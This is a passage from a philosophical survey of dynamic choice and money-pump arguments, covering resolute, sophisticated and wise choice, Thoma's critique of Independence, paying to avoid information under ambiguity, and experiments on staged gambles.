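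They work instead with a consumer that has the second and third properties and breaks its plans in some trees. For a standard class of these preferences, they prove that the consumer keeps its plans in the investment problem if and only if, at any given date, the best available portfolio is worth the same certain rate of return on every branch. Intuitively, this consumer divides its wealth in the same proportions whether it is rich or poor, so it has no reason to revise its plans when luck has changed only its wealth and not how good its opportunities are.

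Where the condition fails, the losses depend on how willing the consumer is to shift spending over time. Assuming fairly high risk aversion and asset prices fitted to data, Kubler and colleagues find very small losses for consumers reluctant to shift spending, about 1% for somewhat more willing ones, and about 4% for very willing ones. They can construct cases with large losses, but doubt that real markets produce them.

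An economist choosing a model may well accept a loss of 1% to keep the other two properties. Hammond could grant all these figures and keep his verdict, as could Gustafsson, who holds that a single possible failure is enough to condemn a preference. Without that premise, an agent that rarely faces the troublesome decision trees could keep separability and reduction, occasionally break a plan, and lose very little.

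## Resolute choice, or sticking to a plan

Unlike Machina's agent, a resolute chooser may carry out its plan while preferring to do something else. McClennen (1990) developed the idea of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In *Connections* (2012), a chapter in the book's online edition, McClennen presents it as a practical solution for agents who can't stick to their plans because they evaluate options in ways that violate expected utility theory. Resolute choice is also a common answer to money pumps in general.

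### A bargain between present and future selves

Lotito illustrates the idea with an example of Hammond's. Someone is thinking of trying an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does harm, would next prefer never to take it, and would least like to become an addict. But anyone who starts will come to prefer carrying on. A myopic person starts and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. A resolute person starts, and then stops on schedule despite wanting to go on.

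It isn't obvious why the later self, who wants to go on, should obey the earlier self who made the plan. McClennen treats an agent at different times as a series of selves that can cooperate, and he requires the plan to be better for all of them than what would happen without cooperation. In Hammond's example, the sophisticated person who can't cooperate in this way never starts taking the drug, so the later self has a reason to stop on schedule only if it, too, would rather have had the drug for a while than not at all. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a book chapter about the proposal, describes the same condition as a requirement that a plan be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent carries it out.

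Selves can cooperate in this sense without the earliest one deciding for the rest. In the earlier example, a woman may wake up brainwashed into doubting a hypothesis. Today she likes both of the bookmaker's bets and dislikes his offer to buy the second one back tomorrow. If she is brainwashed, she will like the first bet and the buyback, and dislike the second bet. If today's self decides alone, she buys both bets and refuses the buyback. Rabinowicz notes that McClennen might prefer a compromise in which she takes only the first bet, which both selves like.

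The Upfront Money Pump easily meets McClennen's condition. The agent starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can accept A⁻ at node 1, B at node 2, or C at node 3. Reasoning backward, it pays for A⁻ immediately. But its preferences never change, so at every node it would rather have A than A⁻, and it can keep A by refusing every offer.

If the agent can count on itself to keep A at node 3, the plan takes willpower only at that node, where the agent must keep A even though it would rather have C. Its preferences already favour both earlier refusals. It reached node 3 only because it expected to keep A there. If it had expected to take C, it would have paid at node 1.

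The harder problem is choosing the plan. Refusing twice and then taking C would also be better than A⁻, and the agent prefers C to A. Rabinowicz warned that some cycles may leave no option worth choosing. McClennen assumes that none do, because he thinks a reasonable way of evaluating options must leave the agent something to choose. Rabinowicz reports that Howard Sobel doubted whether even that is enough. As the agent settles on A, it becomes more certain of getting A, and C may then look more welcome. If this happens with every option in the cycle, the agent can't settle on any of them.

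### An exploiter who repeats his offers

Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter repeats refused offers until three rounds are over, so refusing each offer once is not enough to avoid exploitation. He offers to swap the agent's A for C, then C for B, then B for A, each for a small fee, and moves to the next trade only after the agent accepts the current one. The outcome therefore depends only on how many trades the agent makes.

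| Trades made | Final holding |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C minus one fee |
| Two | B minus two fees |
| Three | A minus three fees |

The agent prefers each row to the row above it. It will therefore trade in the last round, whatever it holds. In the second round it knows this, so accepting means making one more trade in total than refusing would, which it prefers. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so the agent trades three times and ends up with A, minus three fees. Rabinowicz proves that it would also trade in every round of a longer series, provided the fees never add up to enough to reverse a preference.

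Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later replaced this pump because it requires the agent to trust itself even after a foolish choice. Gustafsson shows how the pump can fail without that trust. Suppose the agent expects to make mistakes after accepting the first trade, so that accepting would leave it with C and refusing would leave it with B. It then rationally refuses the first trade. All the mistakes it predicts would therefore follow an irrational choice, and it is hard to insist that the agent must expect to choose well after such a choice.

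A resolute agent can plan to refuse in all three rounds. If it expects to return to backward reasoning once it has left the plan, only the last refusal goes against its preferences, as in the Upfront Money Pump. Accepting in the first round would then lead to three trades, accepting in the second would lead to two, and the agent prefers A to either result.

Other plans are more puzzling. Suppose the agent plans to accept the first two offers and stop. Rabinowicz points out that, after the first trade, the agent could refuse the second offer, accept it when the exploiter repeats it in the last round, and end up with the same thing for the same fees. To explain why a resolute agent keeps to its plan, we have to suppose that it cares how it reaches an outcome as well as which outcome it reaches.

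### Six things that resoluteness could mean

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent sticks to its plan and argues that none of them defeats the money-pump arguments. The accounts differ in what happens at node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent has planned to keep A but could have C instead.

| How the agent sticks to its plan | What happens at node 3 |
|---|---|
| It acts against its preference | It prefers C but keeps A |
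| It revises its preferences when it adopts the plan | It now prefers A and keeps it |
| It loses the ability to deviate | It may prefer C but can't take it |
| It has a second-order preference for being steadfast | It prefers C, but its wish to be steadfast leads it to keep A |
| It cares about the plan, and outcomes record whether it kept the plan | It prefers "A, having kept the plan" to "C, having broken it", and keeps A |
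| It deviates only when it prefers to | It prefers C and takes it |

Readers disagree about which of these McClennen meant. Lotito describes a resolute agent as choosing one option while preferring another. Rabinowicz reads the same book as describing an agent whose preferences change once it adopts a plan. He adds that in 1997 McClennen expected the right account to combine revised preferences, the inability to deviate and second-order preferences, but admitted, "I have not yet worked out an account that I find fully satisfactory."

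### Keeping A while preferring C

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against the preference one has at the moment of choice. If the agent still prefers C after taking into account everything it cares about, it has no reason left to choose A.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that an agent deciding whether to stick to a plan should compare what it gets by following the plan with what it would have had if it had never adopted it. At node 3 that means comparing A with A⁻, and the agent prefers A. Gustafsson replies that this preference was a good reason to adopt the plan at node 1, but A⁻ is not available at node 3. The alternative there is C, which the agent prefers to A.

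Gauthier's reply contains no mistake in reasoning. He judges an action by the plan it belongs to, whereas Gustafsson judges it by what the agent can still get, as separability requires. Whether McClennen's appeal to cooperation succeeds depends on the same disagreement. The self at node 3 has gained from the earlier refusals, but it keeps that gain whether or not it now does its part. Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice looks compelling only from a perspective that can't guide action. An observer of the whole tree can see that the resolute agent does better, but the agent at node 3 has to decide what to do there.

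Part of the dispute is about what "preference" means. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, proposed defining an agent's preference at a node as what it would choose if that were its only choice, which can differ from what it chooses there as part of a longer series. On this definition, an agent that prefers C and keeps A is doing something in a series that it wouldn't do in isolation, and nobody has yet shown that this is irrational. Gustafsson uses "preference" in a stronger sense, to mean how the agent ranks the options once it has considered everything. Keeping A while preferring C in that sense does look irrational, but a defender can deny that the resolute agent has such a preference.

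Agents with ordinary preferences can also do badly if they give plans no authority. Gustafsson discusses an infinite series of offers, each of which gives the agent more money. The agent can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay a fee. Accepting one more offer and then stopping is always better than stopping now. A resolute agent could plan to stop after accepting a thousand offers and then do so. Gustafsson thinks the agent wouldn't find this plan compelling when the time came, because the number was arbitrary, and he tentatively suggests turning down even the first offer.

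Gustafsson's agent therefore gives up any amount of free money because it can't treat its earlier decision as a reason to stop. He accepts that agents in this situation forgo sure gains, but he sees a sign of irrationality only when an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. His position is consistent, but it makes it harder to argue that acting on an old plan is plainly pointless.

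### Coming to prefer A

If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, the agent no longer acts against them at node 3. Gustafsson's main objection is that this concedes the argument, because cyclic preferences still seem irrational if agents have to replace them to avoid exploitation.

*McClennen on Resolute Choice* explicitly concedes that acting resolutely means acting on one's genuine preferences and so preserving their transitivity. An agent that is resolute in this sense has no cyclic preferences to defend.

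McClennen's defenders can resist Gustafsson's argument if the change in preference is temporary. The agent prefers C to A in ordinary life, comes to prefer A for the length of this plan, and goes back to preferring C afterwards. To show that the original preference was irrational, Gustafsson must assume that any attitude an agent has to drop to avoid a sure loss was irrational to hold. The woman who fears brainwashing is a counterexample. She could avoid the bookmaker's trap by matching today's beliefs to the worse ones she may have tomorrow, but her evidence supports the beliefs she has today.

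This reply is sound within its limits, but it shifts the burden of proof to defenders of cyclic preferences, who need support for those preferences comparable to the woman's evidence for her beliefs. Someone who prefers whichever option is better in ninety-nine respects out of a hundred may have such support, but the academic who wavers between rank and salary has a weaker case.

Gustafsson also objects that revising one's preferences is an extra option. The agent could turn down the first offer with or without a change of preferences, and the tree for the pump contains only one of these options. If we add the other, we can also suppose that changing one's preferences takes effort, which the agent would pay up to $50 to avoid. If the fee for A⁻ is $20, the agent will pay it, and the pump works again.

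Rabinowicz had already answered the first part of this objection. Adopting and following a plan would be a single extra option only if the agent carried it out like a robot. A resolute agent faces a new decision at each node and could still deviate, so the tree hasn't changed. This seems right for an agent that keeps A by an effort of will. But Rabinowicz's reply doesn't remove the drawback that Gustafsson attaches to a change of preferences, and it can't help an agent that has lost the ability to deviate. In the pump as described, the agent can accept C at node 3. An agent that can't is in a different tree, just as Odysseus has fewer options when tied to the mast than when free. Gustafsson adds that people who have made plans ordinarily can break them. The appeal to lost ability therefore fails as a defence against the original pump.

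### Caring about having kept the plan

A second-order preference is a preference about one's preferences or about how one acts on them. An agent might want C more than A and also want to be someone who sticks to decisions. Gustafsson objects that the axioms apply to preferences that take everything into account, which should already include the wish to stick to decisions. This seems correct, because if that wish is strong enough to make the agent keep A, then all things considered it prefers "A, having kept the plan" to "C, having broken it".

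Describing outcomes this way is a problem for the money-pump argument. The agent had cyclic preferences between plain A, B and C, but need not have them between the more detailed outcomes now in the tree. Gustafsson therefore has to limit what an agent may rationally care about. He uses John Broome's principle that two outcomes count as different only if an agent may rationally prefer one to the other.

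He then asks why the agent at node 3 should care about a decision it made at node 1. Its reasons for that decision no longer apply, and having made the decision is not a new reason. Apart from the plan, the agent prefers taking C to keeping A, as it did when it made the plan.

But people care about keeping their word to others after the original reasons have lapsed, and few would call this irrational. A defender can claim that promises to oneself are similar. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. At node 3 the agent is both parties, and would apparently be glad to release itself. Someone who simply values constancy can still keep the plan. Gustafsson can rule this out only by making a substantive claim about what is worth caring about, which he acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal theory of rational preference.

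### Lost opportunities and sunk costs

The agent might instead dislike being money-pumped for its own sake. In the simple three-trade pump, the agent holds B at node 3 and can trade it for A⁻. It would normally make this trade, but doing so would complete the pump, so it keeps B. Gustafsson considers this a case of honouring a sunk cost, like sitting through a dull play because the ticket was expensive. Taking A⁻ counts as being pumped only because the agent could once have kept A for free, and by node 3 that opportunity has gone.

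The charge is less convincing for the Upfront Money Pump, where the exploiter asks for his fee at the beginning, while the agent still has A. Gustafsson replies that nobody can pump the agent at nodes 2 and 3, so its dislike of being pumped makes no difference there. The agent would take C at node 3 and therefore B at node 2. At node 1 it can predict that it won't keep A, so it should regard A as a cost that "will be sunk".

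This stretches the idea too far. A cost is sunk when nothing the agent does can recover it. At node 1 the agent can still keep A by refusing three times, and only its own later choices could prevent that. But the dislike of being pumped doesn't help the agent much either, because it turns down A⁻ and ends up with B, which it ordinarily likes less than A⁻.

A resolute agent that keeps A at node 3 hasn't paid anything, so it has no literal sunk cost to honour. But it has refused B, and if it took C, it would leave with something it likes less than B. Some philosophers propose that agents with incomplete preferences should never choose something worse than an option they have already refused. The resolute agent could keep A by following a similar rule. Gustafsson would object that B is no longer available and so shouldn't matter.

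The best answer is that a disposition to care about lost opportunities is useful. An agent that has it, and knows this, can refuse A⁻ at node 1 and end up with A. People rely on something similar when they buy theatre tickets in advance to make sure they go. But this is a reason to have the disposition at node 1, while Gustafsson is asking for a reason to act on it at node 3. Anyone who accepts separability will think the agent has no reason to act on it then.

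### Deviating only when one prefers to

On the most modest account, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. At node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump, it prefers to deviate, so it takes C and can't escape the pump. The rule makes a difference in pumps where the agent has no preference between its remaining options. Suppose it can't rank A against B, or A against B⁻, which is B minus a fee. It has refused B because it planned to keep A, and it can now choose between A and B⁻. If it follows the rule, it keeps A and avoids ending up with B⁻ when it could have had B.

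Gustafsson thinks it isn't irrational to abandon the plan here. The agent originally had no reason to favour A over B⁻. It ruled out B⁻ only because B was available and better, and B is no longer available. The present choice of B⁻ isn't irrational, although it makes the earlier refusal look foolish.

A defender can accept all this and say that keeping A is also permissible. If the agent can reasonably expect to keep A, it can refuse B without being foolish, even if no rule forbids the alternative. This reply is compatible with separability, since Gustafsson says the rule violates separability only when treated as a requirement of rationality.

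### Wise choice

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz proposed wise choice, a compromise between sophisticated and resolute choice. A wise agent picks the best plan among those it would carry out if it adopted them. Like a sophisticated agent, it predicts its later choices, but it allows that adopting a plan may affect them.

What a wise agent does in the Upfront Money Pump depends on its self-control. If its plans don't influence its later choices, it knows that it would take C at node 3 and B at node 2. The only plans it would carry out lead to A⁻ or B. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it pays. If it has enough self-control, it can also count on itself to refuse everything, so it can plan to keep A.

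Rabinowicz thinks that self-control is desirable but that rationality doesn't require it. People have it in varying degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones. Whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values at the time, including what it believes about its own self-control. A weak-willed agent with cyclic preferences may therefore lose money even though each of its decisions is rational.

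This position involves no error, but it rests on premises that Gustafsson rejects. Rabinowicz lets an agent's earlier resolutions change its later preferences, so Gustafsson would say that the original preferences were irrational. Rabinowicz disagrees, because he denies that being open to exploitation is enough to make preferences irrational. Wise choice also raises a problem for Gustafsson's premise that preferences are irrational if they force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation. If a strong-willed agent and a weak-willed agent have the same cyclic preferences and only the weak-willed one pays, then the preferences alone don't force anyone to pay. Gustafsson can answer that the strong-willed agent is irrational too, either for acting against its preferences or for having had to change them. His case against cyclic preferences therefore depends on his objections to keeping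 the plan as well as on the lost fee.

### Jaffray's procedure

McClennen said that an agent's selves should cooperate, but didn't say exactly how they should agree on a plan. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, tried to turn cooperation into a procedure that an adviser could use. The selves share one aim, which is to avoid dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another available plan would never lead to a worse outcome and would sometimes lead to a better one.

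Jaffray illustrates the problem with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose the agent dislikes unknown odds. It values a $100 bet on red at $33.33, but a $100 bet on black or on yellow at only $20. A version of his example with small round numbers gives it two options at the start:

- Down pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
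- Up lets the agent see the coin first and then pick a bet. After heads it can bet $100 on red, or $100 on black with a bonus of $2 for certain. After tails it can bet on red, or on yellow with the same bonus.

Whatever the mix of balls, Down has exactly a one-in-three chance of winning the $100 prize, so the agent values it at $34.33. If the agent goes Up and bets on black after heads and yellow after tails, it wins the $100 in the same cases and gets $2 instead of $1, so this plan yields $1 more whatever happens. But once the coin has landed, a bet on black has unknown odds. The agent values that bet at $22, including the bonus, and would switch to red. It foresees this and values Up at $33.33. A sophisticated agent therefore goes Down and ends up with $1 less than the plan would have given it.

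In what Jaffray calls justifiable choice, each self promises only that any move it makes will belong to at least one undominated plan. The adviser removes all other moves, and the agent reasons backward through those that remain. Jaffray shows that this stops money pumps and payments to avoid information, but it doesn't guarantee an undominated plan, because the moves may come from different undominated plans and together form a dominated one.

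Even when the method succeeds in avoiding the obvious waste, the agent may end up with something it considers worse. In the urn example, the adviser removes Down, and the agent goes Up and bets on red, which it values at a dollar less than Down. In the Upfront Money Pump, the method removes A⁻, which is A minus a fee. The agent then reasons backward and ends up with B, which it likes less than A⁻.

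Jaffray's other procedures require more cooperation between the agent's selves. In the 1999 version, the adviser lists several undominated plans. The selves then take turns, working back from the end of the tree. Each compares the remaining plans by its own standards and vetoes any that falls too far short of the best one. The agent then picks the remaining plan that it likes best at the start. In the urn example, betting on black after heads costs the later self $11.33 by its own valuation. If the later self tolerates losses of up to $15, the agent gets the better plan, which it values at $35.33 at the start. If the later self tolerates only $5, it vetoes that plan, and the agent bets on red.

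This procedure gives up separability in the agent's choices but keeps it in the agent's preferences, since each self still evaluates its options without regard to the rest of the tree. It can also fail, because the selves reach no agreement if every plan on the list requires too large a sacrifice from some self. Agents with cyclic preferences can't use it, because each self has to assign a number to each plan. At best, it helps agents who violate Independence or dislike unknown odds.

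Jaffray knew that people might wonder why the selves would cooperate. Economists who treat them as players in a game predict that they won't, and that the agent will make the sophisticated choice. Jaffray replied that parts of one mind can't hide their intentions from one another, so none of them can bluff or betray the others. But he uses "self" to mean the part of the agent's present mind that looks after the agent's interests at some later node, so the negotiation takes place entirely at the start. When the agent reaches the later node, it still has to decide whether to honour an agreement that was made on its behalf.

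## Which of the agent's preferences the loss is measured by

An agent that drops a plan halfway has one ranking that favoured the plan and another that favours dropping it. Anyone who says that the agent does badly by its own standards therefore has to say which attitudes set those standards. Thoma (2018) takes up this question in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*. Instrumental rationality means taking the best means to one's ends, whatever they are. Some of the agent's attitudes fix its ends and are beyond criticism, and a theorist can criticise the rest only for serving those ends badly. Thoma argues that the exploitation argument for Independence fails because its defenders switch partway through from one view of which attitudes fix the ends to another.

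### Frieda and the poor lottery

Thoma's example is Frieda, who makes the Allais choices and faces the staged lotteries. Unlike the rank-dependent agent, she breaks her plan in the poor lottery. She plans to gamble on a 10/11 chance of $5M, but after the announcement she prefers a sure $1M and takes it.

On the standard Thoma calls "open prospects", Frieda's ends at any moment are her preferences over the prospects still open to her. This gives her a good reason to be a sophisticated chooser. But it also means that taking the million is no mistake, because she prefers it to the other remaining prospect. She still prefers a 10% chance of $5M to an 11% chance of $1M, but neither gamble is available any more, so on this standard that preference has no bearing on what she should do.

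Now suppose Frieda's ends are her preferences over the prospects that were open at the start, a standard Thoma calls "initial prospects". Frieda has held these preferences all along, so she isn't deferring to a past self. She has to ask which of the original gambles her present action would complete. By this standard she should gamble, as she planned, and taking the million is a mistake. Thoma finds the standard implausible, though she thinks Machina holds something like it when he describes a past risk as "consumed". The standard also removes the support for sophisticated choice, because a sophisticated Frieda takes the million.

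Hammond's theorem, as Thoma presents it, requires Frieda to choose in the sophisticated way and also to end up with the prospect she would have picked at the start. An agent that satisfies Independence does both automatically, but Frieda can't, and neither standard gives her a reason to want to. Counting both sets of preferences among her ends doesn't help. She would then need some compromise between conflicting ends, but having conflicting ends doesn't oblige anyone to give one up.

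### Worse whatever happens

Frieda's critics have a better objection if she pays a fee. Like the rank-dependent agent, a sophisticated Frieda will pay a small fee, say $100, to be bound to her plan. She then ends up with $4,999,900 if she holds one of tickets 90 to 99, and loses $100 if she holds any other. If she had refused the offer and gambled anyway, she would have had $5M or nothing. Paying therefore leaves her $100 worse off whichever ticket she holds, and we can see this without choosing between her two rankings of gambles.

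However, even a loss in every state is a fault only if we limit what can count as an end. Thoma imagines someone with a strong desire for security, who prefers a prospect with one known result to an uncertain prospect that would turn out better whatever happened. She also imagines someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. He could add a free extra piece if the friend on his left wins, but he declines because he wants them to have equal prospects. If desires like these determine a person's ends, we can't call either choice a mistake. The same goes for breaking any other rule about how preferences over prospects should follow from preferences over outcomes, since someone might simply want the prospect that the rule ranks lower.

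To criticise Frieda for losing the $100, we therefore need a standard that Thoma calls "outcomes only". On this standard, only attitudes to outcomes determine the agent's ends, and prospects are just means to outcomes. Frieda cares about money and has less of it in every state than she could have had, so by this standard she has made a mistake.

But Thoma thinks that the same standard lets Frieda avoid the loss without changing her preferences. Her example is a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies. If it can trade 40 cookies for a coin toss that might win it 100, neither accepting nor refusing clearly serves that desire better. Trading 99 for the same toss would be foolish, but Thoma presumes that instrumental rationality permits different attitudes to risk in less extreme cases. Expected utility theorists can agree, since two agents who both prefer more cookies to fewer can have utility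 functions that rank the toss differently.

Thoma argues that if several attitudes to risk are permissible, Frieda's ends don't require her to act on the one she has. She can refuse the binding offer and then gamble, although by that point she prefers the million. Or she can refuse the offer, although she would prefer to pay, and take the million later. Neither course leaves her with less money in every state than another course she could have taken. So on the standard that makes paying the fee a mistake, Frieda can correct the mistake and still violate Independence.

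### A plan that was never available

Teddy Seidenfeld and Isaac Levi offered the opposite defence. Thoma excuses Frieda's preferences because she could have acted against them, whereas Seidenfeld and Levi's defence justifies even paying the fee. A sophisticated agent knows that it will take the million after the announcement, so it cannot choose at the start to refuse the binding offer and then gamble. It can choose only between paying and not paying, and it prefers paying to what would follow from not paying.

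Seidenfeld did not mean to defend every violation of Independence. In 1988 he argued that agents who violate it can make a series of choices that leads to a result they initially ranked below one they could have guaranteed themselves. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Katie Steele thinks the crux of that argument is how the agent should model its later choices when it is indifferent between branches.

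Levi's *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* turned the point about availability into a general objection in 2002, and Rabinowicz explains the reasoning in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*. An agent that accepts a Dutch book offered all at once has chosen something worse than declining the package, which was also an option. When the offers come in stages, the agent at the first node "can only predict what he will do" at the later ones. It can refuse each offer when it comes, but at no time is refusing all of them an option. Levi concedes that an agent with cyclic preferences has to pay for them, but he compares the payment to a tax, and being liable to a tax isn't irrational.

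McClennen anticipated this objection in *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), which describes opponents who think people can make resolutions but can't carry them out. If they are right, a sophisticated agent that pays somebody to hold it to a plan had no better option.

Saying that Frieda "can't" gamble after the announcement could mean two things. If she would be unable to gamble however hard she tried, the defence succeeds, but only because she faces a different decision tree. If she could gamble but won't, because she prefers the million, the plan is unavailable only because she always acts on her current preference. Thoma replies that this habit needs defending. Measuring the loss by her preferences over open prospects would justify the habit, but by that standard nobody can fault her for paying the fee in the first place. If only her preferences over outcomes count, she has no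 obligation to act on her current preference.

Rabinowicz accepts Levi's description of the original pump and changes the example. Suppose the agent could settle the whole series at the start, but never thinks about it as a whole and deals with each offer as it comes. It is then like someone who buys every bet in an ordinary Dutch book because each looks fair on its own. Levi thinks an ordinary Dutch book reveals irrationality, so he has no reason to treat the staged version differently. Rabinowicz thinks both show that an agent that wants to decide things separately had better have coherent attitudes, but that neither proves irrationality. He considers the staged arguments somewhat stronger, because deciding everything together is often difficult and may be impossible when the decisions are spread over time. This is a fair reply to Levi's distinction, but it doesn't apply to the sophisticated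 Frieda, who has thought about the whole tree and pays because of what she found.

Gustafsson answers more directly. He agrees that paying at the first node of the Upfront Money Pump seems rational, given the agent's preferences, but he is criticizing those preferences rather than the choice. The agent can guarantee A⁻ but not A because its preferences are cyclic, so Levi's tax results only from the agent's own preferences.

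The same answer applies to Frieda. She prefers the sure million to the gamble, but reverses that preference when each comes with the same 89% chance of nothing. This violation of Independence keeps a sophisticated Frieda from gambling for free. But Gustafsson's answer requires us to blame a set of preferences for a loss even when every choice along the way was sensible. Levi can refuse to blame the preferences, but he then has to say that the agent is merely inconvenienced when it must pay for what it could have had for free.

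### Paying not to know

Economists call the sophisticated method consistent planning. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) takes the definition from Robert Strotz, who wrote in the 1950s that such an agent chooses the best plan "among those that [s]he will actually follow". Consistent planning is ordinary backward reasoning with an added rule for ties. If the agent will later be indifferent between two options, it can assume it will take whichever it prefers now.

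A consistent planner that dislikes unknown odds may also pay to avoid free information. Siniscalchi's urn resembles Jaffray's and holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. In a version of his example, the agent bets on amber or on blue, and wins $100 if the ball drawn is that colour or green. It values a bet at the lowest expected payoff consistent with what it knows.

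Before the draw, the agent values a bet on blue at $66.67, because it wins if the ball is blue or green, and 60 of the 90 balls are. A bet on amber wins if the ball is amber or green, but there may be no green balls, which would leave only 30 winning balls, so the agent values it at $33.33 and prefers blue. Now suppose that somebody will tell the agent whether the ball is green before it bets. If the ball is green, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of amber is at least one in three, while the chance of blue could be zero, so the agent switches to amber. It would then win only if the ball is amber or green, and before the draw it values that prospect at $33.33. It will therefore pay any fee below $33.33 not to be told. Suppose the fee is $10.

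| What the agent does | Amber ball | Blue ball | Green ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for silence and bets on blue | −$10 | $90 | $90 |
| Listens and bets on blue anyway | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Listens and switches to amber | $100 | $0 | $100 |

The top row is $10 worse than the middle row whatever the colour. A resolute agent gets the middle row because it plans to bet on blue, listens to the news, and still bets on blue. Since the news won't change what it does, it has no reason to pay to avoid hearing it.

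The problem extends beyond the urn. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove a general result that assumes no particular way of valuing bets. Suppose an agent would rather bet that a coin lands heads than that extraterrestrial life exists, and would rather bet that the coin lands tails than that no such life exists. The agent is about to learn whether the coin and the existence of life "match", meaning that the coin lands heads and life exists, or the coin lands tails and life doesn't exist.

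1. If they match, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on life does. The agent becomes indifferent between those two bets, and likewise between tails and no life.
2. If they don't match, a bet on heads amounts to a bet on no life, and a bet on life amounts to a bet on tails.
3. Suppose that, on learning they don't match, the agent would like the bet on life at least as much as the bet on heads. Then it will lose its present preference for heads over life whatever it learns.
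4. Suppose instead that it would still prefer heads. By step 2, it would then prefer no life to tails, so it will lose its present preference for tails over no life whatever it learns.

Either way, the agent can foresee losing one of its preferences. If the bet it now prefers costs slightly more, it will switch to the other bet after hearing the news, and a sophisticated agent will pay a little more to avoid hearing it. Elga and Gustafsson also construct a version that works against myopic and naive choosers. Their proof assumes that an agent ignores the possibilities it has ruled out. Machina's agent doesn't ignore them, so the proof doesn't apply to it. A resolute agent may have all the preferences the proof describes, but it doesn't act on the later ones.

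Siniscalchi thinks that paying to avoid information is less paradoxical than it looks. A consistent planner that receives information can also act on it, and this freedom may do more harm than the information does good, so avoiding the information works as a form of commitment. The information can also do more good than the freedom does harm. In another of his examples, with numbers filled in, a signal is right four times in five about which of two options pays $100. An agent that can bind itself to follow the signal values it at $70. An agent that can't values it at only $10, because its caution about unknown odds will lead it to do the opposite of what the signal suggests. It should still listen if listening is free.

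He also shows that consistent planning doesn't require treating the agent as several selves. The agent can have a single ranking of whole decision trees at the start. In the urn example, it would be indifferent between a tree that leaves its later bet open and one that allows only amber, and would prefer a tree that allows only blue to either. We can infer that it expects to choose amber and wishes it wouldn't. In general, removing options that the agent will later reject doesn't change the value of the tree. Siniscalchi has to restrict this principle to options the agent will strictly reject, because extending it to ties would force nearly all the standard models back into dynamic consistency and rule out the preferences he wants to study.

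A defender of the sophisticated agent could say that we should judge it by this ranking of trees, which makes it right to pay for silence. But this reply blocks criticism in the same way as before, because paying can't be a mistake if rankings of trees fix the agent's ends. Judged by the agent's preferences over outcomes alone, paying is still a mistake, because the agent loses the $10 whatever the colour of the ball.

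### What an expected utility theorist can still contest

Thoma's dilemma succeeds against anyone who hopes to derive Independence from instrumental rationality alone. To fault Frieda for paying, they have to measure her loss by her preferences over outcomes only. To conclude that she must change the preferences that violate Independence, they also have to rule out her keeping those preferences and acting against them, and measuring the loss by outcomes only gives them no way to do that.

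Her weakest premise is that an agent may act against its attitude to risk because other attitudes would also have been permissible. An expected utility theorist can accept that the Cookie Monster may take either the 40 cookies or the toss. But if it has concluded, all things considered, that the 40 cookies are the better choice, taking the toss looks like weakness of will. This criticism treats the preference as the Monster's own verdict on how to pursue cookies, and faults the Monster for ignoring it. It doesn't imply that the toss is bad in itself or that prospects are ends. Gustafsson holds that choosing against an all-things-considered preference is irrational. If we add this claim to outcomes only, both of Frieda's ways out are irrational, since each requires her to choose against her preference once.

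Thoma can reply that the added requirement isn't instrumental. Frieda loses nothing she cares about in every state by ignoring her verdict, and here she saves $100. This reply seems right, so the expected utility theorist has to defend the requirement as a matter of coherence and can no longer use the lost fee to persuade someone who doesn't yet care about coherence.

Another limit of Thoma's argument is that it doesn't justify keeping A at node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump for an agent with cyclic preferences. The argument works for Frieda, and so may justify the Allais choices, because her two rankings concern gambles, while her ranking of sums of money never changes. But an agent with cyclic preferences that keeps A turns down C, which it prefers as an outcome. In discussing temptation, Thoma says that acting against one's current preferences over outcomes seems instrumentally irrational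 in its own right.

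## How people choose in staged gambles

Some of the arguments so far rest on claims about what people can do. McClennen thinks an agent can carry out a plan it would rather drop, while Levi thinks an agent can only predict its later choices when it starts. Machina's agent still takes a risk into account after surviving it. Economists have tested whether people behave in these ways by paying volunteers to play gambles that unfold in stages. The results can show that people are able to choose in a certain way, but not that choosing that way is rational, since most people may be making the same mistake.

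### Splitting a gamble into stages

Many of these experiments start from the common ratio problem, a relative of the Allais gambles. Many people who prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50 also prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. The second choice cuts both chances of winning to a quarter of their size. This pattern violates Independence, because each new option is the old one mixed with the same 75% chance of nothing.

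An experimenter can also run the second choice in two stages. The subject first faces a 75% risk of leaving with nothing, and anyone still in then chooses between £30 and an 80% chance of £50. People who switch in the one-off problems must violate at least one of separability, dynamic consistency and reduction, and comparing pairs of tasks can show which.

| One group chooses | Another group chooses | If the groups differ, people violate |
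|---|---|---|
| With no earlier risk | After surviving the risk | Separability |
| After surviving the risk | Before the risk, with no chance to revise | Dynamic consistency |
| Before the risk, with no chance to revise | Between the equivalent one-off gambles | Reduction |

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) gave different groups different versions of the problem, with real money at stake. They found a violation of what they call timing independence, roughly the principle tested in the second row. This fits poorly with Machina's account, in which the agent makes the same choice before and after the risk and violates separability instead. Two later experiments, from 2000 and 2001, also found more evidence against other principles than against separability.

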